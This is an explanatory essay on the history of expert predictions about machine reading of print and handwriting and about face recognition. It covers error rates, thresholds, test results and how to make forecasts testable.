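# Predictions about machine reading and face recognition, and what they teach about forecasting AI

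## The tasks, the measures and what makes a prediction testable

Pattern recognition means assigning an input, such as an image, to a category, such as a letter of the alphabet or a particular person. Since the 1950s engineers have built machines for three such tasks: reading print, reading handwriting and recognising faces. Over the same decades the people closest to the work have predicted, often in print and with dates, when machines would manage each task. The outcomes are now known, so these expert predictions can be checked, while most forecasts about current artificial intelligence cannot be checked yet. Checking them takes care, because "a machine that reads" has meant very different things.

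### What goes in and what comes out

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of printed or typed text into text that a computer can store and search. In *Automatic Character Recognition*, a survey of the field for the US National Bureau of Standards, Mary Elizabeth Stevens (1961) defined recognition as the machine choosing one character from a set of possible ones. The Optophone, a 1912 reading aid for blind people, did not meet this definition because it turned the shapes of letters into patterns of sound and left the listener to identify the letters.

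Handwriting recognition has the same kind of output, but its input is less regular, since slant, size and letter shapes vary from writer to writer. Garrido-Munoz, Rios-Vila and Calvo-Zaragoza (2025), in *Handwritten Text Recognition*, distinguish writing with a digital pen, where the machine also receives the order and direction of the strokes, from scanned writing, where it receives only the image. Recognizing a single handwritten digit means choosing among ten categories, while reading a line of running script means producing a string of characters whose length is not known in advance. Programs for running script look for the text *y* that is most probable given the image *x*. By Bayes' theorem, that is the text with the largest product P(*x*|*y*) × P(*y*), where the first factor measures how well the text accounts for the ink and the second how likely the text is in the language. Stevens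 had already described how the second factor helps with print. No English word contains the sequence "acoui", so the "o" is probably a badly printed "q".

General-purpose AI models now transcribe handwriting too. Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition*, tested models that take a photograph of a whole page and an instruction in plain English and return the transcription, with no separate step for finding the lines.

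In a face recognition system, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a detector finds the face in a photograph, a feature extractor turns it into a list of numbers called a template, and a comparator scores how similar two templates are. A high score suggests that the two photographs show the same person, while a low score suggests either different people or a bad photograph. Verification compares two images to check whether they show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Identification searches a database for the person in a new image.

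All three tasks have easy and hard versions, and performance often differs more between versions than between machines. Restricted input is material that someone has made easy for the machine, such as a special typeface, digits in boxes or posed photographs. Unrestricted input is material as it occurs in ordinary life. In 1961 Stevens ranked the factors that decide whether a reading machine is feasible and what it costs. The quality of the input came first, and the sophistication of the recognition logic was among the matters "of far less significance". Face recognition also depends on the quality of the input. The National Academies report that the leading programs of 2023 found the right person in 99.9% of searches through mugshots of 12 million people, but that accuracy falls sharply when the subject is not posing under standard conditions.

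### Counting mistakes

For text, the usual measure starts from the smallest number of single-character changes that turn the machine's output into the correct text. There are three possible changes, for a wrong character (substitution), a missing one (deletion) and an added one (insertion). The character error rate divides their number by the length of the correct text, as in this formula from *HTR-ConvText* (2025):

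$$CER = \frac{S + I + D}{N}$$

Suppose the correct text is "send nine blue lamps", which has 20 characters including spaces, and the machine returns "send mine bluer lmps". It has replaced an "n" with an "m", added an "r" and dropped an "a". Three errors in 20 characters give a character error rate of 15%. The word error rate applies the same formula to whole words, and since three of the four words are wrong, it is 75%. Both rates count every error equally, although a customer ordering lamps would mind "mine" for "nine" much more than the missing "a".

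A machine can also reject an input, leaving it unread and passing it to a person. Stevens distinguished rejects from errors, such as reading an "A" as an "R". The machine scores how well the input fits each known character and rejects it if the best score falls below a threshold, so a designer can raise the threshold to get fewer errors but more rejects. Stevens wrote that a system with a strict threshold could often keep errors down to about 1 in 100,000 characters, but that this left more work to do by hand. Customers in 1961 were demanding that error rate or lower, while their own staff commonly made an error in every 1,000 characters they punched or every 500 they typed.

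A machine that rejects many words can still be worth buying. In Stevens's example, typists key 100,000 words at 2.5 cents each, for $2,500. A machine that costs a tenth of a cent a word and rejects 40% of the words costs $100, plus $1,000 for typists to key the rejects. It might therefore save more than half the money, and a salesman could fairly say that it worked despite the rejects. A Navy test from the same survey shows that one trial can yield several measures. After staff had screened out badly prepared documents, a commercial reader handled 80% or more of the typed samples, with an error rate of 3.03% by document and 0.33% by character.

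Face recognition has a similar pair of mistakes. The false accept rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly calls a match. The false reject rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly calls a non-match. The system calls two faces a match if their similarity score reaches a threshold, so raising the threshold lowers false accepts and raises false rejects.

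The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that British police use to search their national database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for a person who was in a set of about 180,000 reference images and 3,914 for a person who was not.

| Similarity threshold | Person in the database: searches that missed the right face | Person not in the database: searches that returned a face anyway |
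|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 finds another 2.4% of the people who are in the database, but it raises the share of searches that point to an innocent stranger from 0.2% to nearly a third. Depending on the threshold, a vendor could accurately advertise "99.8% found" or "no false matches" for the same program on the same photographs. These rates are per search, and each search makes about 180,000 comparisons, so they are not comparable with the rates for a single pair of faces. They also average over groups with very different rates. At a threshold of 0.80, 0.04% of searches for white subjects and 5.5% of searches for Black subjects produced a false match.

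For this reason, a program's accuracy can't be given as a single percentage, as Patrick Grother, who runs the face recognition tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards), explains in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Testers conventionally fix either the false accept rate or the false reject rate and report the other. In March 2026, for example, Biometric Update reported that in NIST's verification tests one company had a false reject rate of 0.0108, or about 1%, on border photographs at a false accept rate of one in a million. A claim that gives only one of the two rates is close to meaningless, and many old predictions give neither.

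### Rules and learning

There are two ways to build a recogniser. In the older one, a designer decides which features to measure and writes the rules that connect them to categories, for instance that a capital "A" has one enclosed white area. Such rules are easy to understand, but small variations can break them. Stevens compared two typewriters of the same make and model and found that one printed an "A" with a small hole at its apex, which gave the letter two enclosed areas. The other way is to collect many examples labelled with the right answer, run each through a program with adjustable numerical weights, and shift the weights a little whenever the answer is wrong. Convolutional neural networks, which are programs of this kind, came to dominate image recognition in the 2010s. The first layer slides small grids of weights across the image, each responding to a simple pattern such as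 an edge wherever it appears, and outputs a set of smaller images that map where those patterns occur. Later layers do the same to the previous layer's output, with a simple non-linear step in between, so they respond to larger and more abstract patterns. The last layer gives a category or, for faces, the template. The network has to learn what an "A" or a nose looks like from labelled data, and the National Academies describe face recognisers that learn from images of between tens of thousands and tens of millions of people.

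### Three things "it works" can mean

A demonstration means a machine does the task once, in public. Test parity means it matches people on a fixed test. Routine use means it does the job daily without special care. Years can separate these milestones, so a forecast that does not name one may be right by one milestone and wrong by another.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer predicts in 1965 that machines will read doctors' prescriptions within ten years. In 1973, a laboratory machine transcribes a dozen prescriptions in front of reporters, all written by one doctor with careful handwriting. In 2004, a program matches a panel of pharmacists on a test of 5,000 scanned prescriptions. In 2019, a pharmacy chain begins using such a program every day on whatever prescriptions customers bring in. The prediction comes true two years early if a demonstration counts, 29 years late if the machine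 must match pharmacists on the test, and 44 years late if it must be in routine use.

A claim of test parity means little unless it specifies the test, even though parity looks like the most objective of the milestones. Stevens thought comparison with human readers was misleading in most cases, because people bring expectations to the page. In one experiment she cites, people who saw an ambiguous curve with the word "eight" reproduced it as an 8, and people who saw it with the word "two" reproduced it as a 2. People also err erratically, by skipping a line or losing attention, while a machine tends to make the same confusion every time, so its errors can be found and corrected. She advised comparing only costs, times and error rates, on the same or similar material.

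A very high test score also doesn't amount to routine use. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the best programs searched portraits of 12 million people and failed to put the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. Grother's team still rejected the idea that recognising frontal photographs was solved. Many of the programs on the market did much worse. For at least 5% of images, the search often succeeded but with a score so weak that only a human reviewer could tell the true match from a false one. A weak score does little harm in a police investigation, where the investigator sets the threshold to zero and reviews a list of candidates every time. It matters more for a border watchlist, which has to return nobody for almost every traveller.

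### What a usable prediction contains

Scoring a prediction requires knowing who made it, when they made it, what event it describes, the deadline, and how confident the forecaster was. Most of the difficulty is in defining the event, which needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the prediction has come true.

Stevens quotes a forecast that is hard to test. O. N. Minot, who wrote an earlier survey, said in 1959 that the level of research and interest "suggests strongly" that within two to five years machines would perform "much more complicated tasks of 'visual' recognition". The forecast has a deadline and a rough level of confidence, but it doesn't specify an event that would show whether it came true. If a machine of 1963 read two more typefaces than a machine of 1959, people could disagree about whether its task was much more complicated. Minot also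 held that the reading of handwriting, among other advances, awaited "mostly the necessary economic push". That claim has no deadline, and any delay could be blamed on a lack of economic push.

IBM's promise for its 1418 reader, in the same survey, is less exciting but far more useful because customers could check it. Deliveries were to begin in early 1962, and the machine was to read one named IBM typeface at ten characters to the inch, or a variant of it at seven. Cautious predictions can be as untestable as enthusiastic ones. In its own 1957 survey, the Bureau judged that "considerable development effort will still be required" for reading full pages of text, which would have been true whether the effort took three years or thirty.

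The invented engineer could have written a more testable prediction: "By the end of 1975, a machine will transcribe 1,000 prescriptions, drawn at random from 20 pharmacies, with a character error rate no higher than that of two working pharmacists, and I put the chance at 70%." This names the input, the measure and the milestone. The 70% also makes it possible to check calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that come true, and to calculate the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s rarely gave such numbers. Whoever scores their predictions now has to turn phrases like "suggests strongly" into more definite claims, and often has to choose the milestone too, which can decide whether one counts as correct.

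The relevant forecasters are insiders, people whose work gave them direct knowledge of the machines. Stevens's survey mentions all four kinds: researchers, funders, system builders and official surveyors. The researchers included Sakai at the University of Kyoto, who demonstrated a prototype reading machine in February 1961. The funders included the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, which commissioned the Bureau's first survey and had its own page reader. System builders such as IBM, Farrington and Rabinow Engineering knew their own products best, but they also had the strongest reason to sound hopeful because they were selling them. Official surveyors such as Stevens visited the other groups and recorded what they found. NIST has done similar work for face recognition since 2000 by testing vendors' programs itself. If a newspaper repeats a company's delivery date, the insider is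 the company, not the newspaper.

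## Printed text: what was predicted and what happened

In 1929 the inventor Gustav Tauschek applied for a patent on a machine that would "replace reading by a person". The first optical reader to do regular production work was installed in 1955 by the publisher of Reader's Digest. It came from Intelligent Machines Research, which the engineer David Shepard had founded and which later became part of Farrington. By 1961 Farrington had more than 40 machines at customers' sites. Other suppliers had begun delivering theirs only in the previous few months, according to the National Bureau of Standards survey by Mary Elizabeth Stevens.

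### Matching against stored shapes

Many early reading machines used template matching, which compared an unknown character with a stored picture of every character the machine could read. Each stored picture was a photographic negative, with a clear letter on an opaque background. The machine projected an image of the unknown character onto each negative. If the character matched the letter, its dark image covered the whole clear area and almost no light reached a photocell behind the negative. If they differed, light from the white paper passed through part of the clear area to the photocell.

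Two engineers at the Bureau, Greenough and Gordon, built a demonstration model on this principle. They put 26 capital letters, nine digits and a blank on a loop of film and ran the loop past each typed character. For each frame, a circuit measured the total white paper visible through the clear area in each of six slightly different sideways positions. It accepted the first frame whose total fell below a threshold, so the order of the frames mattered. The ink of a printed Q covers the clear ring of the O negative, so the Q frame had to come before the O frame. The last frame was completely opaque, so a character that matched no other frame always matched that one and was rejected. The model read one character every two seconds. A predecessor that Jacob Rabinow's group built at another government laboratory in 1954 had taken a minute per character.

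The method worked on fairly good typing, but with little margin for error. The threshold had to be smaller than the short bar that distinguishes a G from a C, so a gap or smudge of about that size could make a character unreadable. Each new typeface also needed a full set of negatives. A page reader that a Burroughs subsidiary built for the US Army saved work by testing only 96 points of each character instead of its whole shape. But its designers had chosen those points by comparing the capitals of one standard typewriter face, so it still read only one typeface.

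### Changing the print to suit the machine

If a machine could read only one typeface, its owner could choose one that was easy to read. The American Bankers Association took this approach in 1956, when it recommended that banks print the numbers on cheques in magnetic ink. By the time a cheque reaches the sorting machine, it may carry a teller's stamp, pencil marks, grease and sticky tape, which interfere much less with a magnetic reader than with an optical one.

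Designers also redrew the characters. National Cash Register divided each digit into an upper and a lower half and placed one or two vertical strokes in each half, in any of five positions. The machine read each digit as two short codes, and the horizontal strokes were there only so that people could read it too. Farrington first developed its "Selfchek" digits for oil companies' charge plates. These digits differed from one another by at least two strokes, so losing one stroke could not turn one digit into another. Some account numbers also included an extra digit that let the machine calculate a digit it had failed to read.

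Retailers could not use the banks' solution, because a shop prints its records at the till. In 1959 their trade association formed a committee, which recommended optical reading so that shops could keep their plastic charge plates, cash registers and adding machines. Standard typefaces for general use followed. *Optical Character Recognition in Information Processing* (Suen, about 1973) describes the two main ones. OCR-A, an American standard of 1966, put machine reading first, while OCR-B, a European standard of 1971, looked more like ordinary print. Paper forms changed as well, as shown in a 1960s IBM promotional film described in Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* (2025).

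Some of these typefaces have stayed in use longer than the machines they were designed for. According to Vice's *How Computers Learned to Read*, North American and British cheques carry the magnetic typeface E-13B, and bank cards still use Farrington B, which Shepard conceived. A cheque reader could succeed commercially without bringing machines any closer to reading books.

### The forecasts of 1957 to 1973

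The Bureau had made this distinction between easy and hard material in its 1957 assessment. It saw "reasonably good prospects" for reading a small set of good-quality characters on paper that the user could control, but expected whole pages, ordinary typewriting at normal spacing and foreign-language material to take much more work. The prediction about easy material came true at banks and oil companies within a few years. The Bureau gave no date for the harder material, but it was broadly right about the difficulty.

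In 1959, O. N. Minot predicted that "much more complicated tasks" of visual recognition would be automatic within two to five years, a period that ended in April 1964. The devices he listed as profitable at the time were modest ones that read capitals and numbers in selected typefaces or counted simple objects. Two years later, Stevens found "rather less progress, with certain notable exceptions," than she thought one might have expected, given how many organisations needed such machines. More companies were developing readers, but the number of readers in productive use had not risen significantly. She partly blamed customers, who wanted higher speed, lower cost and better reliability all at once, and who waited for the hardest problems to be solved before trying machines already on sale.

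In her closing chapter, she forecast more specifically that at least half a dozen suppliers would consider building a machine to read several hundred different characters, at hundreds or thousands of characters a second. That many characters would cover perhaps four or five typefaces with capitals and small letters. She expected the prototype to cost $350,000 or less and take 12 to 18 months. She added that the suppliers' optimism often rested on small, specially designed character sets, and that many had not yet shown that their methods would extend to larger ones.

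That doubt was justified. Suen reports that most reading machines of the 1960s cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million and could read only one or two typefaces. Stevens's suppliers were roughly right about the price but wrong about what the machines could do. If Minot's forecast refers to machines in routine use, it was wrong for print, although laboratories had demonstrated more capable machines.

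The US Social Security Administration provides the best record of a machine reading print that nobody had prepared for it. Every quarter employers sent in about 100 million lines of wage records, half of them in machine-readable type, with a number, a name and an amount on each line. The agency began looking for a reading machine in 1964, and IBM built a single one. *An Overview of Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Technology and Techniques* (Gronmeyer, Ruffin and colleagues, 1978), a survey for the US Navy, reports that it accepted 52 to 55% of the lines and had an error rate of about 4%. Its successor in the 1970s, a machine that Recognition Equipment had modified to read about 400 typefaces, accepted 68% of the lines and also had an error rate of 4%.

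Rabinow told the Navy's surveyors that the standard commercial error rate for machine print was 1 in 100,000 characters, the rate customers had been demanding in 1961. This is compatible with the 4% figure because the two describe different material. If the 4% is a share of lines, each bad line contains one mistake, and a line holds about 40 characters, the error rate on employers' typing was about 1 in 1,000 characters. On those assumptions, the error rate on print from uncontrolled sources was about a hundred times higher than on the print for which suppliers quoted their rates.

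Suen's article also said there was "little doubt" that optical character recognition would become one of the most prominent technologies in information processing within twenty years. He expected standard typefaces to encourage cheap, special-purpose machines, and thought the difficulty of reading the hundred or more existing typefaces was "self-evident". The technology was common in offices by the early 1990s, but ordinary computers had made it so, using software that read typefaces nobody had standardised, which Suen had considered the hard route.

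### McCarthy's five years

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, made the most confident forecast. In his memo *Optical Character Reading Is Still an Unsolved Problem* (1980), he called for machines that could read books, magazines and newspapers in any typeface. New disks held 2.52 gigabytes per unit, and he argued that a national library could now economically store everything ever printed and let people consult it from a terminal over the telephone. He also thought that the CIA could use such machines to monitor thousands of foreign publications, and that offices could use them to redirect and search their mail.

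According to McCarthy, government agencies paid for much of the research on machine reading in the 1950s, and companies turned some of it into machines for special typefaces. In the early 1960s the agencies "decided to declare a victory" and left the research to industry. Almost twenty years later, he wrote, no company would accept a fixed-price contract to read books into a computer. A contractor on a fixed price pays for every reject and correction, so the refusal suggests that companies could not tell in advance how much correction a book would need.

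He then forecast that the technical problems of "a cost-effective character reading attachment for a computer" were "solvable in less than five years with extremely high probability of complete success", on the condition that people first gave up the myth that the problem was already solved and not worth a scientist's attention. He proposed that the government pay for one or two years of large-scale reading on existing equipment, to find and fix its faults. It would then invite proposals for a camera-based machine that could read pages directly. A secretary would take a letter to the machine and use it to read the text into the office computer.

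McCarthy's confidence is easier to understand given that a working system already existed. Information International, a Californian company, had built Grafix I in the early 1970s. It read from microfilm and showed the characters it could not recognise on a screen for an operator to type in. McCarthy accepted that it had read many books and magazines, in several languages, with satisfactory error and reject rates. But it was too expensive for anyone without a very large job, and the company thought the market was too small to justify developing a cheaper one. He thought it would take five years to make a working method cheap and convenient.

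The other promising company was Kurzweil, which sold a machine that read books aloud to blind people. McCarthy judged the machine inadequate for entering text into a computer, because it relied on the listener to guess missing words, notice nonsense and try again. He did not mention that Kurzweil also sold a machine built for data entry, which the survey by Gronmeyer and colleagues had described two years earlier.

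| Machine | Price in the 1978 Navy survey | Price in McCarthy's 1980 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Grafix I | about $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Kurzweil Data Entry Machine | $117,000 | not mentioned |
| Kurzweil Reading Machine, for blind people | $50,000 | $25,000 |

The Navy's surveyors quoted an error rate of 1 in 20,000 characters or better for the Data Entry Machine on good-quality print, once an operator had trained it on the material. At that rate, the machine would make about 25 mistakes in a book of 500,000 characters, but suppliers choose the print on which such figures are based.

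McCarthy's later revision of the memo, *Optical Character Reading Is Still an Unsolved Problem* (1982), is in a file dated 1 April 1982. It adds that Grafix I was cheaper than retyping, even by typists overseas, as long as its owner kept it busy. It keeps the forecast of less than five years. The original deadline was August 1985, but it becomes about April 1987 if the revision is read as a new forecast.

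### What was on sale at the deadline

*OCR* (1986) assesses the best-known machine, the Kurzweil Data Entry Machine, after more than five years of using it to run a reading service for academics. It appeared in Literary and Linguistic Computing in January 1986, five months after the first deadline. According to its abstract, the machine could learn new letter shapes and read typeset and typewritten text in different typefaces, in any script whose letters do not join. With the help of a built-in list of about 33,000 English words, it read up to 30 pages an hour on good text. At that rate, a 300-page book took ten hours. Speed and accuracy depended heavily on how well the operator had trained the machine. Dictionaries and bibliographies were difficult because their typefaces change so often, and newspapers were unsuitable.

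Touching letters were still a research problem, because a template or a list of features is of little use until the machine has found where one letter ends and the next begins. Shlien and Kubota (1986), in *Optical Character Recognition of Touching Characters*, proposed separating them in typeset text by breaking the line into fragments and searching for a string of letters that would fit.

McCarthy's forecast missed its deadline if judged by what a customer could buy. The leading machine could not read newspapers, which he had named in his first paragraph. It cost more than $100,000 when it came out and needed a trained operator, so a secretary could not simply use it to read a letter. In his defence, machines were reading books for university scholars before the five years had passed, and he had predicted what research could solve if the government funded the programme he was still requesting.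 If the forecast counts as a miss, its 95% probability gives a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

The office reader arrived a few years late. Caere began selling OmniPage, a program for ordinary personal computers, in the late 1980s. Hewlett-Packard had started work on its own reader in 1984 and spent ten years on it, according to Smith's *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine*.

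### The Nevada tests

Until the 1990s most published error rates came from suppliers, each using its own documents. The Information Science Research Institute at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, then began an annual test that gave every system the same pages. *The Fourth Annual Test of OCR Accuracy* (Rice, Jenkins and Nartker, 1995) reports that the test grew from six systems and 278,000 characters in 1992 to eight systems and more than three million characters. The material included business letters, US Department of Energy reports, articles from the 100 best-selling American magazines, and English and Spanish newspapers. To qualify, a system had to run without human help on a personal computer or a workstation, though the organisers made an exception for Hewlett-Packard's research prototype. Five of the eight ran on personal computers with 8 megabytes of memory. McCarthy had imagined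 a more expensive "attachment", but reading a page required only a scanner and software.

The testers needed a correct text for comparison, so four typists keyed every passage independently and a program found where they disagreed. They scored programs by character accuracy, which is 100% minus the character error rate. The pages of the Energy Department sample used in 1993 averaged almost 1,800 characters, so even a program with 99% accuracy would leave about 18 errors to correct on each.

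Errors were concentrated in a minority of pages. Rice and colleagues divided the pages of each sample into five equal groups by how well the typical program had read them, and the worst fifth accounted for 50 to 60% of all errors. In the Energy Department sample, it accounted for 70 to 80%. Those pages had broken letters, touching letters, creases, skewed lines, difficult tables, text on shaded backgrounds or ink showing through from the other side. Average accuracy therefore describes few actual pages, because most documents needed little correction and a minority needed so much that retyping them might have been quicker.

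Image quality mattered as much as in Stevens's 1961 ranking. When the testers reduced the scanning resolution from 300 to 200 dots per inch, errors rose by about 50% for letters and reports, 75% for magazines and English newspapers, and 200% for Spanish newspapers. Raising the resolution to 400 helped little or not at all. On letters sent by fax in standard mode, only two systems got more than 90% of characters right.

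The institute also tested running several programs and having them vote on each character, to compensate for the weaknesses of single programs. The Information Science Research Institute (1994) found that two such voting systems corrected large percentages of the errors but were less effective on degraded text. Programs tend to fail on the same characters where the letters have broken up on the paper.

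The 1995 test also measured how well the programs flagged their own errors. A program could print one mark in place of a character it could not read and another before a character it had identified with low confidence. An editor who checked only marked characters could correct between 20 and 45% of the errors by inspecting half of 1% of the text. Checking more marked characters brought smaller gains, because a growing share of them were correct.

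The main accuracy scores also covered only part of the task. People had drawn boxes around the blocks of text on every page and numbered them in reading order, and they had excluded equations, advertisements and labels inside figures. In a separate trial, the programs had to find the blocks and their order themselves. Two of the eight could not attempt this, and others failed too often for Rice and colleagues to report a result. A program could recognise nearly every letter on a magazine page and still join the first line of one column to the first line of the next.

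### Whole libraries

Work towards McCarthy's national library could begin without machines that could read. The Library of Congress (2012) dates serious work on digital texts in libraries and universities to 1971, when the first Project Gutenberg text, the Declaration of Independence, was typed into a mainframe at the University of Illinois. Scholars founded several more text archives over the next two decades. But collections typed by hand stay small, and scanning on the scale McCarthy had in mind began only in 2004, when Google started digitising the holdings of large research libraries.

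These projects got round the accuracy problem by showing readers a photograph of the page and using the machine's text for searching, so an error usually causes a missed search result and not a misprint. Rice and colleagues explain that searching tolerates errors better than reading does, though the advantage is smaller than it looks. If a program gets 90% of words right and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 1 in 100 chance of missing both occurrences of a word that appears twice in a document. But the same defect in the type or the scan often spoils every occurrence of a word, which makes a complete miss much more likely.

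The early surveys of optical character recognition have themselves been read by machine, so the results are easy to inspect. In the online copy of the Navy's 1978 survey at the US defence department's technical archive, the machine's version of the cover has "Teholg and Tecnniques" for "Technology and Techniques", which is five errors in 25 characters, or a character error rate of 20%. The paragraphs inside are mostly clean. In the copy of Stevens's survey on NIST's website, the prose is easy to read, but a table of character sets has become stray letters and symbols. These copies don't show what the best software of 2026 can do, but they are what a search of those archives uses. The errors are mostly in display type and tables, much as they were in the Nevada tests.

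Stevens predicted that optical methods would "ultimately" deal with large volumes of text "typed or printed without prior restriction". She gave no date, but the prediction has come true for ordinary modern print. Hackaday remarks that people now expect to point a phone at some text and get a flawless reading.

The newest reading systems are general-purpose AI models that transcribe a whole page at once. They produce the text piece by piece, basing each piece on both the image and what they have already written. This is a powerful form of the old rule that "q" is more likely than "o" before "ui", and it helps with faint or broken letters. It also changes the typical error. A 1995 program that could not make out a word would print a reject mark, or something like "markars", which a proofreader can spot without looking at the original. A language model can put a plausible word or even a whole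 sentence where the page has something else or nothing legible. On a page with several columns or a complicated table, it can also skip a passage or put the parts in the wrong order and still produce smooth text. Somebody has to compare the output with the page to find such errors, which is the labour that reading machines were supposed to save.

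## Handwritten digits, forms and addresses: what was predicted and what happened

Handwriting varies more than print, so engineers who wanted machines to read it began with separate digits. A digit has only ten possible values, and cheque amounts, order quantities and (in the United States from 1963) ZIP codes are written entirely in digits.

### Eighty per cent in 1961

Mary Elizabeth Stevens wrote in her May 1961 National Bureau of Standards survey that machines had already recognised handwritten numerals "with accuracies of 80% or better". That accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because a machine that reads each digit correctly 80% of the time will read a whole five-digit code correctly only 33% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

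People did much better. In Scientific American in August 1960, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser put the human error rate at about 3% for hand-printed characters seen in isolation. A machine that was 80% accurate made about seven times as many mistakes. The comparison is rough and probably favours the machine, which had only ten digits to choose from, while the human readers also had to consider letters.

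In 1955 and 1956, IBM worked on a document reader called VIDOR. Its developers thought it would be good enough if it read 80% of documents and left the other 20% to clerks. IBM's product planners compared it with punched cards and decided that it rejected far too many documents, and it never became a product.

Suppliers still expected handwriting readers soon. Stevens reported that the British company Solartron would produce a prototype for handwritten numerals in 1961. Rabinow Engineering was demonstrating a device in its laboratory, and at a computer conference that year IBM showed an experimental one, which read only "constrained" handwriting. Prototypes did appear, as promised, but no company sold a reader for handwritten numbers until IBM did in 1966.

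### Teaching people to write for machines

IBM made progress partly by constraining how people wrote. Masterson and Hirsch (1962), in *Machine Recognition of Constrained Handwritten Arabic Numbers*, described a scanner for handwritten numerals and a study of how well a group of people could write numbers within the scanner's constraints.

IBM showed a handwriting reader to the public at the New York World's Fair, which opened in April 1964. Visitors to its pavilion wrote a date on a card, in a form such as 3-9-1861, and fed the card to the reader. A computer then looked up the date in a file of New York Times headlines and printed one on a souvenir card. *IBM and the 1964 World's Fair* (Spicer, 2014) notes that the reader could read only numbers and that IBM's own brochure called it "experimental". In its booklet for the pavilion, IBM predicted that machines would "eventually" read handwriting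 directly and so speed up data processing, but did not say when.

According to Fund's *This Date in History*, the exhibit probably used a method that E. C. Greanias and colleagues at IBM published in 1963. A spot of light from a cathode-ray tube scanned the card twice. The first pass found the digit and measured its size. The second followed the digit's outline, adjusting for size and position so that the circuits treated a small 5 in a corner the same as a large 5 in the middle. The circuits divided the digit into 12 zones and recorded which of eight compass directions the line took in each. They then checked for features such as straight strokes, line ends, "lakes" (enclosed areas, as in a 0) and "bays" (areas open on one side). The engineers chose the features that identified each digit by examining 3,000 handwritten examples and using their own judgement.

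IBM's press release called the limits on writers minor. Writers had to avoid curlicues, steep slants, large breaks in a line and digits that ran together. In a separate experiment that Fund cites, the system recognised 92% of digits from untrained people and 99.3% from people who had learned to write for it. Training the writers removed about nine errors in ten without any change to the machine. A date like 3-9-1861 has six digits, so if errors were independent, the machine would read about 61% of untrained writers' dates correctly and 96% of trained writers' dates.

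IBM's 1287, released in 1966, was the first reader on the market that could read handwritten numbers. That October, Science News ran an article headed *Handwritten Numbers Can Be Read by Machine* (1966). The headline was accurate, but a reader could easily have missed that it held mainly for people who wrote their numbers the way the machine required.

When Japan's post office introduced postal codes in July 1968, it asked the public to write the digits in printed boxes on the envelope, and sorting machines from Toshiba read them. This was routine, nationwide use of handwriting recognition, but only for digits written in boxes.

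Letters were harder to read than digits, partly because there are more of them and several look like digits. In 1967 the American company Recognition Equipment announced a module that could read 26 capital letters, ten digits and four other symbols by comparing each character with stored patterns. It cost $150,000, on top of at least $750,000 for the reader it attached to, according to the McGovern Foundation's *Oct. 11, 1967*. Computerworld's headline was "Large claims made for handprinting reader". The company advertised that its readers could replace whole departments of keypunch operators and had saved customers millions of dollars, but those savings came from the main reader, not the new module.

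In 1974 the American National Standards Institute turned the rules for writers into a national standard, the *Character Set for Handprinting*, which the US government adopted for its own use. A digit had to be about 0.18 inches tall, give or take 0.04. A vertical stroke could lean by no more than about 11 degrees. The gaps in a 3 had to be at least 0.04 inches wide, and writers could not add loops or serifs unless the standard shape had them. Forms would usually need printed guide lines or boxes as well. The standard was also partly a forecast, because the committee wanted it to last and so included some characters that no machine on the market could yet read.

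Hitachi released a reader for 46 handwritten letters, numbers and symbols in the same year, with a grant from Japan's trade ministry. It was accurate enough for practical work if people followed "simple penmanship rules", according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Hitachi H-8257 / H-8957 Optical Character Readers*. The museum calls it the world's first reader for handwritten letters and numbers, which is hard to reconcile with Recognition Equipment's announcement seven years earlier. The ministry was also funding a much broader programme at the time, the Pattern Information Processing project of 1971 to 1980, which also covered photographs, solid objects and speech.

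Companies could train their clerks to write this way, and in Japan the post office could print boxes on envelopes. But the US Postal Service had to read ZIP codes as people wrote them, in any size and with any pen, often with the digits touching.

### The zip-code network of 1989

Yann LeCun and six colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories described a system for reading those ZIP codes in a 1989 paper in the journal *Neural Computation*, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*. They trained a convolutional network on 7,291 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and tested it on another 2,007. Postal Service contractors had already found the ZIP codes and separated them into digits. A program then scaled each digit to a grid of 16 by 16 grey-level pixels, which the network classified.

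The network processed a digit in four steps:

1. Twelve small filters, each a grid of 5 by 5 weights, moved across the image two pixels at a time. Each produced an 8 by 8 map of where its pattern occurred.
2. Twelve more filters did the same to those maps and produced twelve maps of 4 by 4. Each filter looked at eight of the earlier maps, with a separate 5 by 5 grid of weights for each.
3. Thirty units each took in all 192 values from the second set of maps.
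4. Ten output units, one for each digit, took in the values of those thirty. The network's answer was the digit whose unit had the highest value.

Each grid used the same 25 weights everywhere on the image, so the network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 adjustable parameters. With only 7,291 training digits, a network with many more parameters could have memorised them without learning much that applied to new digits. LeCun's team also tried a network in which every unit was connected to every pixel, and it made errors on 8.1% of the test digits.

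After each training digit, the program compared the ten outputs with the right answer, which was a high value for the correct digit and a low value for the other nine. It then worked backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight had contributed to the error, and adjusted the weights accordingly. The team ran through the full training set 23 times, which took three days on a Sun workstation. (Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt the network in 2022, needed about 90 seconds on a laptop.)

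The finished network misread 0.14% of the training digits and 5.0% (102) of the test digits. Rejecting the roughly 12% of digits it classified with the least confidence reduced the error rate on the rest to 1%. The Bell Labs team used about twice as many examples as Greanias's team had in 1963, and let the program find the features, which Greanias's team had chosen by eye. Unlike Greanias's team, they could not ask the writers to do anything differently.

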